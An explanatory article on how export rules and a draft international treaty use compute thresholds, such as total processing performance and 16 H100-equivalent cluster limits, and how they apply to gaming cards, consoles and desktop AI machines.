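# Compute thresholds and audits for consumer-grade AI accelerators

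## How rules count AI chips

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power set in a law, export rule or treaty proposal. Anyone who exceeds it takes on a duty, such as applying for a licence or admitting an inspector. Lawmakers and researchers have mostly designed these thresholds with large data centres in mind. Gaming cards, desktop AI machines and second-hand data-centre chips are harder to regulate because they are cheaper and far more numerous, and many belong to private individuals.

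All of this hardware contains AI accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic of training and running AI models. SIA (2025), the trade association of US chip makers, uses the term for the high-performance chips behind advanced AI applications. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). The arithmetic for AI models consists largely of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a computer runs the model by multiplying the input by those weights. To train the model, the computer does the same with a huge body of data and adjusts the weights a little each time. Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at the same time.

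People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so a total in FLOP measures the amount of work. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware works. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's FLOP/s rating is then the car's speed.

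Large training runs have needed many chips because they require so much computation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, a fair guess at what a chip delivers in practice, one H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need a little over three weeks. A run of 10^24 FLOP is no longer large. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from a research institute that wants to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability.

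Rules count chips because very few factories can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Scher and colleagues base their whole verification scheme on this scarcity, and on the chips being expensive, specialised and needed in the thousands by leading AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that computing power is measurable, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that others can verify it afterwards. They would treat a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, because training compute doesn't reflect some risks at all and better algorithms can reduce the amount a given model needs.

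The argument for thresholds is strongest for data centres. Pistillo and colleagues claim as one advantage that thresholds don't burden small companies, universities and individual researchers, since only a rich developer can afford to cross them. A rule that covered gaming cards would lose much of that advantage.

### Runs, chips and clusters

A training threshold limits the total FLOP used to train one model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can calculate this figure from its own records, so the authorities don't need to know where the chips are as long as they believe the developer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Because the signatories would not trust one another, the treaty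 also needs a search for existing chips to back up these limits.

A chip threshold applies to each chip individually. The main US export rule for advanced chips, for example, sets a threshold of 4,800 on a scale called total processing performance (TPP). The exporter can take the score from the manufacturer's specifications, and has to know where the chip is going on the day it ships. The threshold itself does not depend on where the chip is a year later.

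A cluster threshold applies to the combined capability of chips that someone holds or uses together. The newest example took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to have a US licence to supply a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total (law firm Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit, the equivalent of 16 H100s, for any group of chips outside a monitored facility.

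Only a cluster threshold depends on location from the start, because someone must know which chips work together before adding them up. Whether a rule covers a chip can also change after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already in a foreign data centre can fall under the new licence requirement if the operator later rents them to restricted customers.

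### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

The TPP scale comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The definition in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The 2 in the formula reflects the industry's practice of counting each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

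If a chip's TPP score differs across bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. BIS also counts only "dense" arithmetic, so TPP excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. Advertised speeds often include this gain.

For the H100 the sum is simple. Its 989 trillion operations per second already count each multiply-accumulate step as two, so the 2 in the formula is already inside the figure:

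989 × 16 = 15,824

It is easy to get 7,912, half the correct figure, by halving the 989 for sparsity (it is already the dense figure) or by leaving out the 2 when starting from MacTOPS. An old US rule offers a check. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the allowance under the same regime at 1,700 H100s. Dividing 26.9 million by 1,700 gives 15,824 again, to the nearest whole number. The November 2026 rule has since abolished that allowance.

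Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 660.8 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024). That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, or one third of the H100's.

Researchers often use the H100 as the unit. One H100-equivalent is 15,824 TPP, so an RTX 4090 counts as 0.33 of one. Under the US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants calculate the total for a group of chips by adding up the TPP of every integrated circuit. The 12 million TPP in the November rule therefore equals 758 H100s, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* rounds to 760.

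Rules can also add up TPP across shipments over time. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires exporters to show that the total TPP of a given product going to China and Macau is at most half the total US customers have received.

### What the score leaves out

TPP is a theoretical speed. BIS bases it on the highest rate the manufacturer advertises, which no real workload sustains all the time. TPP also measures only computing, while SIA lists three parts of an AI system: computing, memory and networking.

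The gap appears when Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, is compared with its RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022. The A100 figures below are from Nvidia's specifications for the model with the fastest links, and the RTX 4090 figures are mostly from Tom's Hardware.

| | A100 (80 GB) | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 5,285 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2,039 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s |
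| Dedicated link to other GPUs | 600 GB/s | none |
| Rated power | 400 W | 450 W |

The RTX 4090's TPP is about 6 percent higher than the A100's, but the RTX 4090 is clearly weaker for many AI tasks. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. It fits on the A100 but is far too large for the RTX 4090 unless the owner compresses it or splits it over several cards.

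Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, matters just as much. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read all the model's weights again for each new token (a word or a piece of one). A smaller model of 20 gigabytes fits on both chips. The RTX 4090 can read it about 50 times a second and the A100 about 100 times, so the A100 can write roughly twice as fast, and the gaming card's lead in arithmetic makes no difference. For jobs that need little memory and a lot of arithmetic, the TPP ranking may well be right. A chip's usefulness for AI depends on the job, which is part of the reason it is hard to score.

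When a job is too big for one chip, several chips must share it and keep exchanging results, and a slow connection delays the work. Total TPP does not account for this delay. Three RTX 4090s add up to one H100-equivalent, but their memory is split into three pools and they have no dedicated link. Together they also draw up to 1,350 watts, compared with 700 for the fastest version of the H100.

The US BIS rule of January 2026 addresses some of these omissions by pairing a TPP limit of 21,000 with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. It also requires applicants to state the bandwidth of the chip's external connections, the capacity of the memory inside the chip's package, and peak power consumption. A gaming card's memory sits outside the chip's package, so it would count towards the bandwidth figure but not the capacity figure.

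A US tariff from the same month uses memory bandwidth to separate chips with the same TPP. It covers chips in two narrow bands, according to the text reproduced by the logistics company Gomsa (2026). One band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP, but only the H200 falls within this band. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both the tariff's criteria and those of the January export rule.

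Neither text mentions software, which determines how much of a chip's advertised peak performance a user gets. Software would be hard to include in a chip's score because it can change while the hardware stays the same. Despite these objections, TPP remains in use mainly because officials can calculate it from a specification sheet. It works well enough for sorting chips that differ by a factor of ten. Near the threshold, where a fast gaming card and an old data-centre chip differ by a few percent, it is a poor guide to which of them matters more for AI.

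### Licensing, reporting, registration and audit

A threshold determines only who or what a rule covers. The rule may then impose any one of four duties without the others.

Licensing requires permission before acting, while reporting only requires telling an authority what one has done or plans to do. The November 2026 rule uses both. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with US headquarters that requires monthly reports instead. Malaysia is also planning a reporting duty. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

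Registration enters a chip in a registry, a lasting record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Unlike a report, which can be out of date a month after someone files it, a registry needs a new entry whenever a chip changes hands or moves. Scher and colleagues want something close to a global registry, with member states locating existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory onwards.

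In an audit, someone other than the owner or seller checks the hardware against the paperwork. The January 2026 BIS rule requires a narrow audit. Before chips are shipped to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm their specifications, which it may do by testing a sample from each batch. This testing cannot show where the chips end up. A US proposal from March 2026 went further toward establishing that. According to Tom's Hardware, buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval, while operators of mid-sized installations would have to disclose their business activities and might have to accept on-site inspections by US officials.

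An audit can find more when the inspector has a registry of the chips that should be in a building. The inspector can then check the chips there against the registry and ask about any that are missing, instead of only counting machines.

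## What makes an accelerator consumer-grade

Anyone who runs a chip registry or inspection program has to decide which chips to exempt. Few people would want a teenager's gaming card in a registry, but an identical card may be running in a server rack in Shenzhen, so an exemption for "consumer hardware" has to define the term.

A rule could classify a chip as consumer-grade by how its maker designed and marketed it, by how capable it is, or by who holds it and where. Under all three criteria, a cheap gaming card in a bedroom is consumer-grade and a hall full of H100s is not, but the criteria give different results for much of the hardware in between.

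### Five awkward cases

The marketing test is the easiest to apply, because an official mostly has to read the product page, but it ignores what happens after the sale. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites news reports of Chinese workshops that recondition gaming cards for AI work by upgrading the memory or changing the card's shape to suit a data centre. The marketing test would still class such a card as a gaming card when it sits in a rack with hundreds of others, and would class a used A100 as data-centre equipment even when a hobbyist runs a chatbot on it at home.

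Workstation cards, which engineers and film studios buy for their desktop computers, are harder to classify. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000, with 96 gigabytes of memory, in workstation and server editions built around the same chip. If the test is applied to the chip, the server edition makes both of them data-centre products, even when a small architecture firm uses the workstation edition in a desktop computer. If the test is applied to the finished card, two nearly identical products get different treatment.

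A capability test avoids that problem. At the US line of 4,800 TPP, the RTX 4090, the A100 and the workstation card (about 8,000) all come out above it, wherever they are. The trouble starts lower down. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a desktop AI machine small enough to hold in one hand, and its advertised speed works out to about 2,000 TPP. But its processor and GPU share 128 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what the RTX 4090 has, so it can run models that don't come close to fitting on the gaming card. (It runs them slowly, since its memory bandwidth is only about a quarter of the card's.)

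Lowering the TPP threshold to 2,000 to cover the DGX Spark would also cover Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, which scores around 2,400 based on Sony's figure of 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The console is poorly suited to AI largely because Sony only lets it run approved software, a restriction that TPP doesn't account for.

Under a holder test, an A100 at home counts as private equipment and a gaming card in a rack does not, as most people would expect. A console or a DGX Spark is consumer hardware in a living room, but not in a warehouse with a thousand others. To apply the test, someone has to know where each chip is, which is the information a registry was supposed to provide. An exporter usually has only the buyer's word for it. Some holders also fit both categories, such as a freelance developer who keeps eight cards in a spare room and rents them out over the internet.

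### The October 2023 rule, step by step

In October 2023 BIS combined the marketing and capability tests in an export rule, which places no duty on someone who buys a card in the United States and keeps it there. The rule uses Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, an entry on the US control list with two tiers, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for weaker ones.

An exporter begins with the chip's TPP. At 4,800 or more the chip belongs in 3A090.a, whatever the maker designed it for. Below 4,800, the exporter also needs the performance density:

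performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count. These are the raised, three-dimensional transistors found in practically all advanced chips. BIS added performance density to stop buyers from getting around the TPP threshold with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. The H100's die, for example, measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of only 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. Each would still fall under 3A090.a, which also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, because area shrinks along with performance and the density stays at about 19.4. A designer would have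 to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get below 1,600, and ten pieces with slow connections between them are much less useful.

The last step is the marketing test. Under Note 2 to the entry, 3A090 does not apply to a chip that scores below 4,800 TPP and that nobody designed or marketed for data centres. Density makes no difference to such a chip. The full set of outcomes looks like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
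|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a, licence needed | 3A090.a, exception NAC available |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a, licence needed | outside 3A090 |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b, exception NAC available | outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b, exception NAC available | outside 3A090 |

The exemption in Note 2 also matters for chips slower than the fastest cards. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 reaches a density of 5.92 if its die is smaller than about 405 square millimetres, as the dies in consoles are. Without Note 2, the PlayStation 5 Pro's chip would be in the same tier as the H100. BIS said the note was meant to keep the new limits from covering more and more non-data-centre chips over time. The exemption also extends to the computer containing the chip, so an exempt chip does not bring a console or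 desktop under a related entry. Exempt chips are still on the control list, under a much less restrictive entry that starts at 8 trillion operations per second and applies anti-terrorism controls.

Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) is an exception to the licence requirement, which in 2023 covered China and several dozen other countries. BIS presumed that it would refuse licence applications for China. To use NAC, the exporter of a fast gaming card needs a written purchase order. For China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter must also notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies then decide whether the exporter may use the exception. NAC is never available for military users. Someone who resells the card inside China does not have to notify anybody. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 additional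 licence applications.

BIS explained NAC under the heading "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip). The heading is misleading because NAC also covers the data-centre chips in 3A090.b. BIS also didn't precisely define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and in the same document it asked the public how to define it.

### Cards that stop just short of the line

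The RTX 4090 was already on sale when this rule appeared. Its TPP of 5,285 places it in 3A090.a, where only the NAC exception distinguishes it from a data-centre chip. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D for China, using the same silicon with fewer working arithmetic units. According to Tom's Hardware, its TPP is 4,707, which is 11 percent below the original's and 2 percent below the 3A090.a threshold.

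Nvidia repeated this with the next generation in January 2025. It advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes the sparsity gain, so it has to be halved before multiplying by the bit length:

3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

The Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, has an advertised speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,750, 1 percent below the threshold. This time Nvidia kept the same number of graphics cores and cut only the AI arithmetic speed, by 29 percent, so a player would hardly notice. A later version, the RTX 5090D V2, also has less memory (24 gigabytes instead of 32) and a quarter less memory bandwidth, neither of which affects its TPP.

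Dividing by die areas of roughly 609 square millimetres for the older pair and 750 for the newer one gives the densities:

| Card | TPP | Performance density | Sold as a gaming card | If marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, NAC available | 3A090.a, licence needed |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | outside 3A090 | 3A090.a, licence needed |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, NAC available | 3A090.a, licence needed |
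| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | outside 3A090 | 3A090.a, licence needed |

To keep the RTX 4090D out of the strictest tier, Nvidia had to get its TPP under 4,800 and also keep selling the card to gamers. Both Chinese versions are well over the density limit of 5.92, so either would fall into that tier if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. Accounts of the 4090D usually mention only the TPP limit.

### Gaming cards after November 2026

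BIS later revised and clarified the 2023 rule. The biggest recent change came with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS's summary of that rule does not mention gaming cards. Holland & Knight name two of the licence exceptions it removed, both from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and neither is NAC. Note 2 and NAC most likely both still stand, though a summary of such a long rule could easily omit a change to either.

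If they do stand, the rules now treat cards on either side of 4,800 TPP more differently than before. The new data-centre control covers everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An RTX 4090 is in 3A090, so it counts towards the limit of 12 million TPP, which about 2,270 of these cards would reach. NAC would not help the exporter, because its 2023 terms don't let it override most end-user and end-use restrictions, and BIS put the new control among those restrictions.

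An RTX 4090D is outside 3A090, so it would not count toward the limit. A data centre could rent 10,000 of them to a Chinese company, about 47 million TPP in total and almost four times the limit, without needing a licence under this control, though other controls on particular buyers might still apply. BIS wrote the exemption with gamers in mind, but it would also cover a warehouse full of servers, because the rule depends first on how the chip is classified and only then on where it is installed.

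The rules are less clear for Singapore and the other four countries where the November rule introduced a licence requirement. The 2023 version of licence exception NAC applied to certain groups of countries, which did not include these five. Unless BIS has widened the exception, a shop needs a licence to send an RTX 5090 to a customer in Singapore, but not to send an RTX 5090D.

The marketing test is also hard to apply at the factory, where a new chip doesn't have a product page yet. BIS's foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), addresses this by requiring chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres, unless the designer has a recognised status or other evidence shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule leaves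 fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. Israeli designers, for instance, can no longer get "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight. An Israeli start-up with a new gaming chip would have to rebut the presumption that the chip is meant for data centres, unless BIS had already approved the company.

### Should marketing count at all?

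IAPS advises BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now. It would prefer a technical definition in the long run but knows of none that chip designers couldn't game. Nvidia has already treated BIS's published thresholds as design targets. Its RTX 4090D and 5090D fall just below the TPP threshold, and the H20, a data-centre chip for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 in the lowest rows of the 2023 rule.

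A marketing condition is harder to satisfy with a small change to the chip, because the maker has to give up open sales to data centres. Nvidia already has a financial reason to keep the consumer and data-centre markets apart, because businesses pay far more for data-centre products. Its driver licence for consumer cards forbids use in data centres, and IAPS note that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. The distinction has also survived changes of policy. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, had exceptions for gaming GPUs, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*.

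Marketing a card for gaming constrains the seller, but it doesn't stop buyers from using the card for AI, since it does the same arithmetic in a rack as in a gaming PC. IAPS itself thinks a determined Chinese effort could legally gather hundreds of thousands of consumer GPUs or more within ten years. It also warns that if gaming cards became the only way to sell into China's AI market, GPU makers such as Nvidia would have a reason to make them better at AI.

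One proposal is to give BIS more discretion. BIS would refuse the exception to buyers on its restricted lists and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, and it would require exporters to check their customers more carefully. The proposal also asks manufacturers to void the warranty on consumer cards used in data centres, and to design consumer and data-centre cards so that officials can tell them apart more easily. This seems sensible for exports, but it makes the definition of a consumer card depend partly on BIS's judgement of each new model. It also only works for cards that need the exception, which an RTX 5090D does not under the 2023 text.

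The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers any chip that can run AI, regardless of how it is marketed, once the group of chips it belongs to is large enough. The scope is this broad because a worldwide ban on large training runs has to hold against governments that want to cheat, and they would look first at whatever hardware the ban leaves out. An export rule can tolerate some leakage because it only has to make it slower and more expensive for a rival to build up computing power.

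But "can run AI" describes nearly every modern processor, including the ones in phones. Only the limit on group size keeps ordinary people out of the treaty's reach, and it doesn't always succeed. An internet café with fifty RTX 4090s would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents even if no one there had trained a model, and so would some animation studios. The treaty's proponents might accept that because they consider the ban necessary for human survival, but a government with more modest aims probably wouldn't. Inspectors would also have to find these businesses.

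### The trouble with "AI chip"

Even without the marketing test, inspectors need a definition, because they can't look at every device with a processor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries could check that nobody is secretly carrying out a large training run. Inspectors would first rule out every site that couldn't carry one out. That probably means labelling some chips "AI chips" and ignoring the rest, as the US export rules do, and perhaps also ignoring sites with only a few AI chips.

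Scher and Thiergart see a problem in distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model. A site with 5,000 chips might look too small to matter and still contribute to a run that exceeds the limit. They expect violators to spread their work out this way under a ban, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Whether a chip can safely be ignored then depends on what other chips it could work with, which inspectors can't determine from the chip alone. Still, 5,000 chips is far more than anyone would keep at home, and Scher and Thiergart are concerned with well-funded governments, not hobbyists.

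A chip's type is little help in telling whether it is controlled, since BIS's examples include graphics, neural, vision and text processors, as well as reprogrammable chips. Score and market distinguish controlled chips from the rest.

Another approach would be to define exempt hardware by what it can't do. In 2023 BIS asked for ideas along these lines and gave the example of a product with up to 256 accelerators that can exchange data quickly among themselves, but that can't send or can't receive more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the product. The owner could run small and medium-sized training jobs, but couldn't usefully join many of these products together for a very large one. Scher and Thiergart find a similar limit promising, with 128 chips as their example. The outside connection would be fast enough for the words a model writes but too slow for the updates that chips must exchange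 during training.

Existing gaming cards don't meet this standard. An RTX 4090 can move about 32 gigabytes per second each way through its standard PCIe slot. Makers would have to build the bandwidth limit into new cards, and owners would have good reason to remove it. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it added a limiter to gaming cards to make them less attractive for mining cryptocurrency. By mid-2022, mining software could bypass it completely. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, but their version also relies on physical access to the chips and continued monitoring, which are much easier to arrange in a data centre than in somebody's home.

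## When small chips are added together

A rule that adds chips together can cover consumer hardware even if it doesn't apply to any single chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues places no duty on someone with one RTX 4090. But 48 of these cards in one building are a "covered chip cluster", which has to be in a facility that the owner's government has declared and that inspectors can visit.

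### The treaty's definition, clause by clause

The definition sets a quantity and a connection. The quantity is anything above 16 H100-equivalents, either of computing capacity or of "accelerator memory":

16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

The treaty also gives the computing limit as 15,824 trillion operations per second, which is easy to misread because a single H100 has a TPP of 15,824. The limit is the H100's 989 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 chips, and the TPP is the same 989 multiplied by 16 bits.

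Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so they fall outside the definition. One of the treaty's examples of a covered cluster is three such servers in one building. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so a single server with eight of them exceeds the limit. The limit is equivalent to 47.9 RTX 4090s, so the 48th card takes the total past it by about 500 TPP.

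Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between the separate machines is above 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. The last condition covers machines in different cities that share a training run over ordinary internet connections. The bandwidth condition covers machines that could easily share a training run, even if they never do. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. However, the Swiss provider Init7 has sold 25-gigabit connections to households since 2021, which reach the limit but do not exceed it.

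"In the same place" is the vaguest of the three. The treaty doesn't specify how close the chips must be or whether they must have the same owner. If it means the same building, then a block of flats where 48 tenants each own an RTX 4090 is a covered cluster, and so is a gaming event where players bring their own PCs. The drafters surely don't intend this. They could require common ownership or control, but then someone could evade the rule by dividing the cards among several shell companies.

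Chips below the limit can stay where they are, as long as nobody pools them, moves them to avoid monitoring or uses them for banned training. Governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 4090s total 15,855 TPP, 31 more than an H100, so this would cover a shop's sale of three cards but not two.

### Desktop machines and the memory limit

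A lot of hardware reaches the memory limit before the computing limit, though the memory limit gets less attention. The table shows how many units of each product it takes to exceed either limit, assuming that shared memory counts. The figures for the last four products are approximate.

| Product | TPP | Memory | Units to exceed computing limit | Units to exceed memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
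| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 54 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,000 | 96 GB | 32 | 14 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | 16 GB | 106 | 81 |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 128 GB | 127 | 11 |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | 900 | 512 GB | 280 | 3 |

The fastest gaming cards reach the computing limit before the memory limit, while older data-centre chips reach the memory limit first. A university with three servers of eight A100s each has less than half the computing power the treaty allows, but its 1,920 gigabytes of memory make the servers a covered cluster. Gaming cards can also reach the memory limit first if someone adds memory after the sale. If a workshop doubles the RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes, 27 cards exceed the memory limit instead of 54.

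The results are strangest for desktop machines whose processor and GPU share one large pool of memory. Apple's M3 Ultra Mac Studio, launched in 2025, has up to 512 gigabytes. Apple doesn't publish a speed comparable to Nvidia's, but outside estimates of about 28 trillion operations per second at 32 bits work out to roughly 900 TPP. Three of these machines with the maximum memory fit on a desk and together have 1,536 gigabytes, well over the limit, but about half the computing power of one RTX 4090.

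Whether these machines together are a covered cluster depends on what "accelerator memory" means, which the treaty doesn't define. The drafters' calculation includes the 80 gigabytes attached to each H100 but leaves out the server's ordinary memory, which is often larger. That distinction works when a machine has two separate pools of memory, but a Mac Studio or a DGX Spark has only one. The GPU uses that pool as its working memory, so the natural reading is probably that it counts.

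Whether a group of machines exceeds the limit depends on how much of their memory counts. By default, Apple's operating system lets the GPU use about three quarters of a large memory, which for three machines would be 1,152 gigabytes and below the limit, but the owner can raise that share with a single command. Nvidia's DGX Station, a far more powerful desktop machine, has roughly 750 gigabytes that its GPU can reach, but only about a third is attached to the GPU itself. Two of them exceed the limit if all of that memory counts, but are far below it if only the attached memory does.

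An owner might also argue that a Mac's processor isn't an "AI chip", since the treaty reserves that term for chips designed primarily for AI. But the treaty's scope is broad, and the definition may also include hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The owner of a DGX Spark could hardly make this argument, because Nvidia sells it as an AI machine. Ten Sparks have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and are allowed, but adding an eleventh creates a covered cluster with the computing power of 1.4 H100s.

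Scher and colleagues included memory to stop people from training a forbidden model on many small groups of chips, each below the computing limit. This makes some sense, because when the links between sites are slow, each group usually has to hold its own copy of the model, so a cap on memory limits the model's size. Three Mac Studios, however, are too slow for such training. At half their estimated speed, they would need more than seven years to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval. They are good at running existing large models, which the treaty is meant to keep legal. A minimum amount of computing power, say two H100-equivalents, would exempt the Macs and a dozen DGX Sparks but still cover the university's A100s.

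### Why sixteen?

The main reason for 16 is how long a training run would take. The drafters assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits, and that they achieve half their peak speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that rate, someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule in 7.3 days, by passing 10^22 FLOP, but would need two years to reach 10^24, above which the treaty bans training altogether. The drafters accept this because they think whatever 16 H100s can train in a realistic time is probably harmless, provided the treaty's ban on research also stops people from finding much better methods.

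A third training limit weakens the argument. The treaty also bans "post-training" (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP if the model predates the agreement. Sixteen H100s can reach that limit in 73 days. Many powerful models are already free to download, so a small group with a hidden cluster would more likely modify one of those than spend two years training a new one.

Scher and colleagues also want to leave hobbyists alone. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. They are also right that nobody would cross the limit by accident with a few old games consoles, since doing so takes 81 PlayStation 5 Pros.

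The price is less reassuring for gaming cards. At the launch price of $1,999 each, 38 RTX 5090s would reach the computing limit for about $76,000, or 15 percent of the drafters' figure of $500,000. Cards became much more expensive in 2026, but even at three times the launch price, 38 would cost less than half that figure. A private owner would probably have trouble with electricity first, because 48 RTX 4090s can draw 21.6 kilowatts, more than the supply to many European homes can deliver.

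The last reason is that small clusters are hard to find. The drafters expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think it may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because even smaller clusters would be harder to find. They nevertheless mention that the treaty's technical body could later lower the limit to eight, which two Mac Studios would be enough to reach.

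### Too low, or too intrusive

One published estimate makes the limit look absurdly strict. It starts from a frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and gives each of the 16 H100s a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, half of which it achieves:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,981 years

The critic argues that training runs of this size haven't caused a catastrophe, so it should be enough to keep them about 50 years out of reach. Even with an allowance for algorithms that need a tenth as much computation, that would permit 64 H100s.

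The drafters have two replies. The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which lowers the estimate to about 990 years. More importantly, runs of that size are far above the treaty's ban, and 64 H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in six months. The tenfold allowance is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, which would use up the allowance in roughly two years if research went on as before.

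The two sides disagree mostly about how much training is dangerous, and their answers determine how large a cluster they would allow. If the treaty banned training only above 10^26 FLOP and kept the same two-year margin, it could allow 1,600 H100s or about 4,800 RTX 4090s, and inspectors would contact hardly any private owners. People who accept the lower ban have good reason to accept a limit close to 16 H100s.

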